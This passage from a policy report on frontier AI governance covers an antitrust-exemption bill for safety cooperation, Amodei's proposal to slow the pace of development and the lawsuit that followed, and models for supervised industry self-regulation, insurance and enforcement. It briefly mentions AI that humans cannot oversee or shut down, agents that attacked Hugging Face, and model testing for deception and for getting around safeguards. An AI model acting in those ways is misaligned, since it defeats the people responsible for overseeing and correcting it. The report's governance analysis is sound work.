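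- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- AI that humans can no longer properly oversee or shut down;
- AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to any of these dangers;
- weak security that could lead to any of them or that benefits a hostile country.

Companies could share information about these risks in good faith. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of models, which covers even the riskiest agreement in the table above. Before a delay, they would have to send the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not need its approval.

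If sued, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a covered risk, with no more than "an insubstantial part" of the action serving another purpose. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop a good-faith delay that was likely to increase the risks overall, as might happen if American developers paused and a less careful foreign company took the lead.

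The sponsors said much more about China than about slowing down. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, presents the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage. Its main example is distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a rival's. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, lists Google and several AI safety groups among the bill's supporters.

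The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and had received no votes by the end of August, according to PolicyRisk's legislative tracker, *S5105* (2026). In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation.

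### A request for a waiver and a lawsuit

On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for slower progress. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons: AI was increasingly speeding up the development of its successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a more capable group might do. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this alone.
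2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei acknowledged that parts of the second step were legally difficult. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between companies or to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A waiver for conversations would fall well short of what his plan needs, because limits on the rate of progress restrict output.

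Sam Altman of OpenAI replied the same day that he welcomed consistent federal safety requirements, but that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting. He and Amodei may have disagreed less than it seemed, because companies can already hire evaluators, publish test results and discuss most safety methods, as Altman's answer implies, but an agreement to limit the pace of AI development would be legally dangerous. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also finds more room for joint safety work under existing law than the argument about a waiver suggests.

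Six days later, on 18 September, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies agreed to slow development, largely on the day of Amodei's essay, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly supported it. They say the slowdown would give customers less for their subscriptions. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

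The plaintiffs don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their difficulty is proving an agreement. Four executives who publicly support an idea haven't necessarily promised one another anything, and Amodei's request for permission suggests he thought the main deal was still to come. But courts can infer an agreement from conduct, so the case would be stronger if the companies then slowed down at the same time. Even a weak case takes money and time to defend, and the plaintiffs filed this one less than a week after a blog post.

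Politicians in Washington were unsympathetic to the companies. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, because the companies could collude and stifle competition. Trump rejected the calls for regulation. The White House accord, which he signed later that month, calls for regular meetings between companies, but his signature doesn't protect the companies from private lawsuits. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by showing that federal officials had known of it and tacitly approved.

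In October, the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business, a moat is a barrier that protects an established company from new competitors.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, then asked its panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities should get special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One respondent said the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, while another thought the engineers' case arguably prevents courts from weighing safety against competition at all. If the second respondent is right, guidance can't solve that problem for an agreed slowdown, because agencies can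 promise not to sue but can't change what a judge may consider.

By November, Amodei was asking for legislation that would itself set the pace of AI development. His proposed principles include speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement. Under such a law, developers would not need an exemption from competition law to slow down.

### The case for an exemption

Just Security makes the fullest case for the Banks and Schiff bill. Its writers are not neutral, since they developed an earlier proposal and their organisation advised the bill's sponsors, but they have evidence that fear of antitrust law prevents even the safest kind of cooperation. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Each company sees only part of a distillation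 campaign, such as suspicious accounts or patterns of questions, so companies would need to share what they know to stop it.

Companies have an interest in blaming antitrust law for their failure to cooperate, and Just Security concedes that competition and personal rivalries may also play a part. An exemption would at least test that explanation, because if developers still refused to warn one another about dangerous flaws, antitrust law could no longer be the reason.

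An exemption could also help government examine models. The June executive order on voluntary review asked for up to 30 days of access before release. Suppose several developers were willing to give 90 days, which would let officials run much longer studies of biological risk. A developer that did so alone would launch two months behind its rivals, but an agreement among the developers to wait could look like an illegal limit on output.

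An exemption for delays would let companies create their own penalties. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a developer gains 2 by skipping the tests. If the developers signed a contract under which anyone caught skipping lost 3, and the chance of detection was 90%, the expected penalty of 2.7 would exceed that gain, so all of them would test. The companies could do this without waiting for a regulator, but the contract would bind only those that signed it.

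### The case against it

The strongest objection is that companies have used safety and technical cooperation to give customers less. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for an agreement with Daimler. The three companies had met to discuss exhaust-cleaning technology for diesel cars and agreed not to compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required, although they were able to. AI developers could likewise use safety meetings to settle on the weakest test that all of them were willing to run.

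A slowdown could also benefit the companies already in the lead. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing down. Amodei writes that a coordinated approach would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may be sincere, but a pause that protects a company's lead as well as the public would be hard to defend under the bill's exclusive-purpose test.

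The bill's safeguards are weaker for delays than for sharing information. Its express ban on price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts applies only to the sharing clause, so the public would have to rely on the exclusive-purpose test for delays. The notices to the Justice Department would also be secret, so customers and smaller rivals might never learn of an agreement that harmed them, and could not then challenge it in court.

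Other critics object to leaving the decision with the companies at all. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Zephyr Teachout argues that the industry is trying to escape existing law through its requests, which include immunity from collusion law and an end to state AI laws. In the Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption "a ruse". They propose instead giving safety talks a suitable structure until "real leadership arrives in Washington".

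Structured talks could achieve a lot under existing law. A neutral chair could keep prices and launch dates off the agenda, publish minutes, and let small developers attend. Developers could exchange warnings and design a common test, but each would decide alone what to do with a model that failed. This would help developers in the assurance game but do little for those in the prisoner's dilemma.

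Government can combine an exemption with a mandate, and some advocacy groups have supported both. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders that government, "not AI companies", should set binding safety standards. At least four signatories, including Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute, had also endorsed the Banks and Schiff bill.

The case for an exemption is much stronger for sharing warnings than for agreeing to delays. A company that learns how a rival's safeguards failed can fix its own, and customers lose almost nothing. A delay keeps products from customers, and a private agreement to delay doesn't bind a developer that refuses to sign. A law requiring every developer to hold back a dangerous model would bind that developer too, and would let officials accountable to voters decide how much danger is too much. If Congress won't pass such a law but will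 allow agreed delays, it could at least require the companies to publish their notices, set an end date and get the Justice Department's consent.

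## Industry bodies that set rules under public supervision

A law can require every developer to hold back a dangerous model, but someone still has to decide how to test for the danger and update the test when it no longer works for newer models. Government can leave much of that work to a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), an industry body that makes and enforces rules for its members. In the strong form of self-regulation, companies have to join the SRO and a public regulator supervises it.

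Two American industries have decades of experience with industry bodies under public supervision. A federally supervised self-regulatory organization polices stockbrokers. Nuclear power companies inspect one another's reactors through a private institute that has few formal powers but is backed by a strong regulator. Most proposals for an AI body copy the stockbroker model.

### How FINRA polices brokers

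The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit organisation that regulates more than 3,000 brokerage firms. Congress authorised bodies of this kind in 1938. For decades, a firm could answer directly to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees financial markets, instead of joining one. Since 1983, nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has had to join one, so a firm that FINRA expels has to stop trading.

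Thomas puts FINRA's budget at $1.3 billion a year, almost as much as the SEC's. The budget comes from compulsory industry fees, so a firm that dislikes an investigation can't cut off the money.

FINRA writes detailed rules on matters such as how firms supervise their staff, keep records and treat customers. A major change needs public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. A minor one takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules itself. It requires a majority of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry.

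Suppose a broker trades constantly in a customer's account just to earn commissions:

1. FINRA's investigators demand the firm's records and the broker's testimony. They can have a broker who refuses to answer thrown out of the industry.
2. If they find a violation, they take the case to a hearing panel, which usually has one professional hearing officer and two members from the industry.
3. The panel can impose a fine, order the broker to repay the customer, or suspend or permanently bar the broker.
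4. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

An AI body with these powers could make developers test their models for biological-weapons risks even in the prisoner's dilemma, where each has an incentive to skip the tests, because no developer could avoid the rule by leaving the body.

### What FINRA has missed

Hardly any similar firms operate outside FINRA, so its members can't be compared with non-members. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used FINRA's public records to track what happens to advisers who break the rules. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of those who did found another job in the industry within a year. FINRA therefore makes misconduct visible, and advisers risk losing their jobs over it, but it does not keep most offenders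 out of the industry.

*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) collects more recent complaints about FINRA. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it over investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said its fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", but in the first year it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label, although SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases and so has an interest in finding misconduct.

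The worst known failure came under FINRA's predecessor, which did not stop Nasdaq dealers from keeping the gap between buying and selling prices wide at customers' expense. In the early 1990s, dealers quoted share prices in eighths of a dollar. Two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed in 1994 that dealers in many large stocks almost never used the odd eighths, which kept the gap at a quarter of a dollar or more. Thomas notes that the SEC responded by requiring more diverse boards, with seats reserved for the public.

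Bernie Madoff's fraud also went undetected until it collapsed in 2008, although FINRA regulated his brokerage firm. The SEC missed it too, despite receiving detailed tips. Adding a public supervisor creates a second chance to catch wrongdoing, but it provides much less than double the protection if the supervisor and the industry body rely on the same records.

Thomas reports that the SEC has consistently found, when comparing SROs with other designs, that their expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh the risk of capture. The SEC has some interest in reaching this conclusion, since it would otherwise have to do FINRA's work itself. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader ...* (Steele, 2026) is more cautious, arguing from the same industry that SROs can play a narrow role in AI but can't replace public oversight.

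### How nuclear operators police one another

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. By the end of the year, nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every American company that operates a commercial reactor belongs to it.

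The main study of INPO is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) by the political scientist Joseph Rees. His title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. INPO gives them several reasons to act on that belief:

- **Peer inspection.** A team that includes experienced staff from other plants spends about two weeks at a plant, usually every two years or so. It watches how people work as well as checking equipment and records.
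- **Confidential ratings.** INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. It tells the company's chief executive the grade but doesn't publish it.
- **Pressure among chief executives.** At a private yearly meeting, the heads of the utilities learn how one another's plants are doing, and a chief executive with a poor plant has to face the others.
- **Insurance.** The mutual company that insures the plants against damage requires INPO membership and takes INPO's ratings into account in its premiums.
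- **The regulator.** The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes binding rules, has its own inspectors at every plant and can shut a reactor down.

The Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows how much self-regulation by the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) depends on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO criticised the plant's management for years, but the company did little in response. In March 1987, the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the company's directors, and its top executives soon left. Rees shows that peer pressure alone had failed with this company, but that INPO's criticism was much harder to ignore once the NRC had acted.

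### Did INPO make reactors safer?

Reactors shut down automatically when their instruments detect a problem, so a well-run plant has few unplanned shutdowns. The average American reactor had about seven a year in 1980 and fewer than two by the early 1990s. Reactors also went from running at under 60% of capacity to about 90% over roughly two decades.

INPO was not the only reason American nuclear plants improved. The NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and utilities replaced equipment, learned from experience and had a financial incentive to keep their plants running without interruption. Because there is no group of American reactors outside INPO to compare against, researchers can't isolate its effect as cleanly as economists isolated that of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme. Still, the nuclear industry's record is clearly more encouraging than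 the chemical industry's.

INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO's peer reviewers nor the NRC's inspectors at the plant had caught the leak, which had gone on for years.

Operators may speak more frankly to INPO's inspectors because the findings stay secret, but the secrecy also keeps people who live near a plant from learning its rating. A public-interest group spent years trying to obtain INPO reports that the NRC held, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep them confidential.

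Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies and a shared fear of disaster. But most utilities in the 1980s were local monopolies that could pass approved costs on to their customers, so they lost nothing by telling a distant utility how to run a reactor better. AI developers compete for the same customers, researchers and investors, and a chief executive might welcome a rival's poor rating or leak it. A more important difference is that no American agency has power over AI developers comparable to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to inspect reactors and stop them from operating.

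### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum could grow into a body like INPO or FINRA. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It publishes advice on testing and managing risk, and its members have agreed to share some information about threats and weaknesses in their models. By Thomas's count, every major frontier developer except xAI is a member.

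The forum can't make a company join, fine it or take its model off the market, and no public agency approves its advice. It resembles INPO but has no ratings, and no insurer or regulator like the NRC behind it. It can still help developers in the assurance game, because rivals who meet regularly can compare methods and agree on a test. But a member that secretly skips the test faces little risk of punishment.

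### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger body on 14 July 2026. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, suggests that the United States set up a federally overseen standards body modelled on FINRA. It would work in stages:

1. The body chooses benchmarks and sets thresholds on them. A model that reaches the thresholds counts as a frontier model, whichever country it comes from and whether or not its weights are public.
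2. Developers voluntarily share such models for testing before release. The tests cover cyberattacks, biological threats, deception and attempts to get around safeguards.
3. The body updates its tests, perhaps every three months at first. It starts by consulting developers but later writes secret tests of its own.
4. Once the tests prove reliable, passing them becomes a condition of release in the American market.

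The watchdog proposed in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (Axios, 2026) would get most of its money from industry. Hassabis wanted a majority of its board members to be independent, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. He hoped it would be running by the end of that year.

The fourth stage is prior approval, with an industry-funded body deciding instead of an agency. Unlike the voluntary stage, it would change the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, because a developer that skipped the test would have no American customers. Kahn quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who understood the practical case for starting voluntarily but wanted independent audits and a "clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory rules. Hassabis offers no date for the move to mandatory testing and doesn't say who decides that the tests are good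 enough, so a developer that prefers the voluntary stage could keep finding faults in the tests to delay the move.

His wording on timing is also weaker than it seems. Developers would share models "up to 30 days" before release, which is a maximum, so a company could share one just two days before launch. Kahn describes the proposal as asking for at least 30 days, which would be much more useful to anyone studying biological risk.

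A test tied to release also misses models that stay inside a company. The prototype involved in the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, might never have reached the body Hassabis proposed, because OpenAI had not meant to release it. Kahn points out that a foreign government could likewise develop a dangerous model for its military and have no interest in selling it in the United States.

The idea quickly won support from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and cautious praise from Sam Altman and Elon Musk. It also appealed to David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, who has generally opposed anything like a licence. Support from companies that disagree about most things may mean the idea is sensible, or still vague enough to suit them all. But Carmi Levy, a technology analyst quoted by Kahn, called it a "self-serving roadmap" for an industry determined to race ahead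 whatever harm it does.

### The reported Standards Authority

The Trump administration was soon considering an independent body to vet models with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, add that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the plan. In the version Kahn describes, the SEC would oversee the new body as it does FINRA. But the SEC's powers over self-regulatory organizations come from securities laws. An executive order could create a voluntary body, but making every AI developer join one would almost certainly require an act of Congress.

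The plan stalled, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). A day later, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on one with other developers, according to a 2026 Straits Times report, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. This confirmation is the firmest public evidence that the project exists.

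Most of the detail about the AI safety body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic comes from unnamed sources. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gives its tentative name and reports that nobody has set out its enforcement powers.

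The fullest account is in the Chinese financial press. 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, relays The Information's reporting that the Standards Authority would:

- support outside testing of models before release;
- set rules for reporting safety incidents;
- spell out how developers should keep the voluntary promises they have already made;
- certify independent auditors.

The working group had reportedly not decided whether the authority would test models itself or who could join. It expected to leave Meta and many open-weight developers out of the first evaluations, though they might be added later if their models crossed a threshold. Possible leaders included former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but the group had not yet approached every candidate. Public reports since September have not confirmed a launch, a leader or a set of rules.

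If these reports are right, certifying auditors could be the authority's most useful early job. The companies that signed the White House accord have promised to engage outside auditors by the end of December, before anyone has agreed what makes an auditor competent. But if the authority certified auditors, three developers would have a say in who may audit them. That would repeat, across the whole industry, the problem Gujarat's factories created when they picked their own auditors.

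李 also quotes someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum and doubted that another organisation would solve much. This person said companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new body. The complaint has some merit, since three of the forum's founders now reportedly want a second organisation for work that overlaps with the forum's.

### A supervised SRO for AI

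Thomas, writing in the legal magazine Lawfare, proposes the most complete design for a body with legal powers. Congress would create a new supervising agency and require every developer above certain thresholds to join a self-regulatory organisation (SRO). The thresholds could combine computing power, revenue and research spending. The agency would recognise the Frontier Model Forum as the SRO. Each member would have a seat on its board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency.

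A developer whose model scored above a danger threshold on the forum's biological test would have to run further tests and submit the results before release. If the results were inadequate, the developer would have to add safeguards or withhold the model. If it released the model anyway, the forum could suspend the model and fine the developer, and the agency could go to court if the forum did nothing.

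| | Frontier Model Forum | Hassabis's body | Standards Authority, as reported | Thomas's SRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Voluntary | Voluntary at first; later, a frontier model must pass to reach the US market | Undecided | Compulsory above legal thresholds |
| Who approves the rules | Its members | The body, with federal oversight | Apparently the body itself | A federal agency, after public comment |
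| Sanctions | No legal ones | None at first; later, exclusion from the US market | Not set out | Fines, suspension of a model, a ban on operating |
| Funding | Its members | Mostly industry | Not reported | Compulsory fees |
| Public oversight | None | Federal, with details undecided | None | The agency can overrule the SRO |

Compulsory fees make it easier for an industry body to criticize its members. Suppose five developers each pay a fifth of a voluntary body's budget. If one leaves after a critical report, the body loses 20% of its money and perhaps its access to that company's models, so its staff have a reason to soften their criticism. Under Thomas's plan, the company would still have to pay its fee and cooperate.

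Thomas argues that compulsory membership ends the race to the bottom, because investing in safety puts no developer at a disadvantage when all must meet the same standard. This is true only for the safety work the rules require. Developers would still compete by doing less of the other safety work, and they would have reason to keep the rules weak. Suspension would also do little about an open-weight model people had already downloaded.

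Stock exchanges offer a way to start without Congress because they are already SROs under the SEC. In December 2026, the Long-Term Stock Exchange proposed AI safety standards that would require companies to have a yearly independent examination and report publicly on their risk policies and safeguards, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). The SEC will review the proposal, whereas apparently nobody outside the industry would review the Standards Authority's rules. The weakness of this route is that developers who dislike the standards can list their shares on Nasdaq instead.

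### Rewards for joining

Some proposals try to attract developers instead of compelling them to join. Under one, which Thomas calls private governance, government licenses several competing private bodies, and a developer that joins one gets protection from certain lawsuits. California's bill SB 813 similarly proposes licensed organisations that verify companies' safety.

Suppose the legal protection that comes with joining a licensed body is worth 50 to a developer. A strict body's rules cost 40 to follow and a lenient body's cost 10, so a developer gains 10 by joining the strict body and 40 by joining the lenient one. Every developer picks the lenient body. Government can prevent this by threatening to withdraw the lenient body's licence, since its members would then lose their protection. If the chance of withdrawal is 70%, the lenient body's protection is worth only 15 on average, and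 joining it brings a gain of 5, so developers do better with the strict body. The threat has to be credible, because developers would still choose the lenient body if the chance were below 60%.

### Insurance as regulation

An insurance mandate is another way to make private rules compulsory. The law requires developers to insure against the harm their models do, and insurers decide which precautions to demand. A company can't release a model without insurance, so the insurer's conditions work much like regulations. INPO's link with the nuclear insurer is a milder example, in which INPO judges the plant and the insurer charges for the risk.

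Suppose a developer has a 2% chance of facing a $1 billion claim, and a new safeguard would cut this to 1%. The insurer's expected payout would fall by $10 million. If the safeguard costs the developer $4 million, the insurer can require it and lower the premium by between $4 million and $10 million, which leaves both better off without any official needing to know anything about the safeguard.

This reasoning fails for the disasters that worry people most. Suppose another safeguard costs $4 million and cuts the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.05%, preventing $50 million of expected harm. If the policy pays at most $1 billion, the safeguard saves the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer has no reason to demand it. The developer isn't worried about the other $99 billion either if it would go bankrupt long before paying it. Thomas makes this point about lawsuits in general.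 Requiring developers to carry insurance fixes the problem only up to the policy's limit.

Private insurance covers only part of the potential cost of a nuclear accident. Thomas notes that private nuclear insurers together offer policies of only $500 million, less than airlines buy for a single aircraft. Under current federal law, reactor operators fund the next layer of coverage themselves, although Thomas describes it as government insurance. If an accident at one reactor costs more than the private policy covers, the owners of every other reactor can owe more than $150 million per reactor. This gives operators a strong financial reason to care about one another's safety, and a similar pool might do the same for AI developers.

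Insurers also need to understand the risk. Thomas says that cybersecurity insurers failed for decades to make their customers safer because data was secret and soon out of date. They have done better in recent years by requiring well-known precautions such as prompt software updates and a second login step. This suggests that insurers could also improve basic security at AI companies by requiring precautions that protect model weights. There is much less reason to expect them to judge well whether a model can help a novice make a weapon, since they have no past claims from which to price that risk.

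### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or rule-makers are bent to serve the regulated companies, often the largest ones. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is especially vulnerable because, by design, the companies help write the rules. Capture can make rules too weak, as when Nasdaq dealers kept a wide gap between their buying and selling prices and their own regulator let them, or too strict for smaller competitors.

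The second kind doesn't require anyone to plot against newcomers. Suppose every developer must spend $20 million a year on the same tests, audits and secure computing:

| Developer's yearly revenue | Compliance cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $20 million | 20% |
| $500 million | $20 million | 4% |
| $20 billion | $20 million | 0.1% |

A cost that could put the smallest developer out of business would barely affect the largest. The largest might even vote for a few more requirements, since as a share of revenue, each one costs the smallest developer 200 times as much as it costs the largest, and the middle developer 40 times as much.

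Thomas replies that this matters less in AI than among small brokers, because frontier developers already spend billions on computing power. For a company spending $2 billion to train a model, $20 million is 1%. This is a good answer for companies that compete by building larger models. It is weaker for a newcomer that finds a much cheaper way to build a capable model, and established developers would have reason to fear such a newcomer.

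A size threshold protects small companies more directly. If the rules apply only above $500 million in revenue, the developer with $100 million pays nothing. But a revenue threshold lets a small company release a dangerous model untested. It also discourages companies just below the threshold from growing, because $10 million of extra sales could bring $20 million of extra costs. Hassabis's threshold is based on what a model can do, so it exempts ordinary start-ups but still covers a tiny company with a dangerous model. An SRO could make this approach fairer by testing models itself and charging fees in proportion to revenue. At 0.1%, the small developer would pay $100,000 and the largest $20 million.

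None of this helps if the rules themselves favour one way of doing business. No open-weight developer could obey a rule that developers must be able to withdraw a released model, however sensible that rule sounds. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear the Standards Authority will become such a barrier and leave open-weight developers without a say in its standards. Hassabis would give these developers a place on the board.

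Outside directors are the usual remedy, and they became a larger part of the stockbrokers' system after the Nasdaq scandal. Thomas expects an AI SRO to have perhaps a dozen members. If each has a seat, the board would need at least 13 independent directors for a majority. These directors would also need their own staff who can judge whether a proposed test is any good. Otherwise they would have to rely on the companies' experts, and their majority would give them little real control.

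Requiring a government agency to approve an industry body's rules gives excluded companies a chance to object before a rule takes effect. Thomas thinks this approval process would work better in AI than in finance, where SEC commissioners struggle to keep up with rule changes from many self-regulatory organizations, because an AI agency would have only one body and about a dozen developers to watch. But those few companies are rich and politically powerful, and the agency might depend on them for expertise. Thomas fairly points out that companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying, which an open rule-making process would partly replace.

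ARI proposes that a federal regulator write the standards, using the industry's knowledge but giving it no vote. This removes the most direct route to capture, though companies could still lobby. It also gives up the speed and higher salaries that make an SRO attractive. An SRO with weak supervision seems the worst of these options, because companies would gain public authority for rules they had largely written for themselves.

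### How much power Congress can give a private body

The American Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws. Courts let Congress give broad discretion to public agencies, but they are stricter when it gives power to private companies. Lawyers call this the private nondelegation doctrine.

The leading case is *Carter v. Carter Coal Company* (1936). Congress had let the producers of most of the country's coal, together with miners' representatives, set working hours for every other producer. The Supreme Court struck down the law, partly because it gave power to companies whose interests "may be and often are adverse" to those of their competitors. An AI law that simply let Google, OpenAI and Anthropic write binding rules for Meta would have the same fault.

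In 1940 the Supreme Court accepted a revised coal law that let industry boards propose minimum prices but allowed a public commission to approve, reject or change them. FINRA's relationship with the SEC follows the same pattern, and Thomas gives his agency the final say over rules and enforcement for this reason.

Horse racing shows that the legality of a private rule-making body can depend on the details of its government supervision. In 2020, Congress created a private authority to write safety and anti-doping rules under the Federal Trade Commission. A federal appeals court held the arrangement unconstitutional in 2022 because the commission could reject the authority's rules but not rewrite them. Congress quickly gave the commission the power to rewrite them. In 2024, the same court accepted the rule-making but rejected the authority's enforcement powers, which other appeals courts upheld.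 In 2025, the Supreme Court told the lower courts to reconsider.

FINRA has faced a similar challenge. In 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably couldn't use a fast procedure to expel the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court was deciding only whether to block the expulsion while the case continued, and it did not strike down FINRA.

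Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, has examined whether an AI version of FINRA could survive such challenges. In his abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he finds a serious argument for giving private experts substantial authority, because government lacks expertise and its procedures are slow. But he warns that supporters may not fully acknowledge the constitutional barriers or the recurring failures of earlier schemes.

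A purely voluntary Standards Authority would largely avoid these limits, because it would exercise no public power. But it could not act against a company that ignored it, and its members could still face antitrust claims. Once Congress made membership compulsory, the supervising agency would need the power to rewrite the Authority's rules and review its penalties.

Emergencies are the hardest case. In Thomas's example, the forum itself suspends a model that a developer released without completing the biological tests. If the suspension takes effect before the agency reviews it, a court might object as it did in the Alpine case, since a developer with only one important product could lose its business before the review is finished. But if the forum has to wait months for approval, the model stays on the market in the meantime. A safer design would let the forum request a suspension and have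 agency officials, who would need to be on call at all hours, issue the order.

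## Enforcement, and when government decides for itself

Regulators need a range of sanctions, from mild to severe. Suspending a model would be far too harsh a response to an incident report filed two days late, and a $1 million fine would be far too light if a developer had hidden proof that its model could help a terrorist. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, who had proposed enforced self-regulation ten years earlier, explain how mild and severe sanctions can support each other.

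### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite arrange sanctions in a pyramid. Suppose a developer has skipped a biological-weapons study that its risk plan promised. An agency with the whole pyramid at its disposal would work upwards:

1. An official calls the company, asks why it skipped the study and agrees a date for running it.
2. The agency sends a warning letter that names the breach and explains what will follow.
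3. It fines the company.
4. It prosecutes the company or the managers responsible.
5. It suspends the company's right to operate, in this case by taking the model off the market.
6. It revokes that right for good.

The agency stops escalating when the company complies, and returns to milder measures if the company cooperates. The pyramid is widest at the bottom because most cases should end there.

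Persuasion takes little staff time, which leaves inspectors free for harder cases. Many managers also want to obey the law, and an agency that treats them as criminals teaches them to hide information and do only what the rules literally require. But other companies will exploit an agency that never does more than persuade. Officials can't tell in advance which companies will do this, so they start with persuasion and choose their next step based on how the company responds.

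A developer is more likely to comply after a phone call if the agency can also impose severe sanctions. Suppose the skipped study would cost the developer $40 million, mostly through a delayed launch, and the largest possible fine is $1 million. If the agency can do nothing worse, the developer ignores the call and the letter and pays the fine. Now suppose the agency can also suspend the model, which would cost the developer $500 million, and the developer puts the chance of this at 10%. Ignoring the agency now costs $51 million on average, so the developer runs the study when the official first calls, and the agency doesn't have to impose either sanction.

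If the developer thinks the chance of suspension is only 5%, the expected cost of ignoring the agency is $26 million, so it skips the study. An agency whose only sanction is drastic usually has this problem, because everyone knows that closing a company is out of proportion to most offences. Intermediate steps make the threat of suspension more believable, because by the time an agency suspends a model, it can show a judge and the public a record of requests that the company ignored.

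California's SB 53 stops at the third step, since it gives nobody the power to suspend a model. Its bottom step is also weak, because no state agency routinely visits developers.

### When companies keep their promises to police themselves

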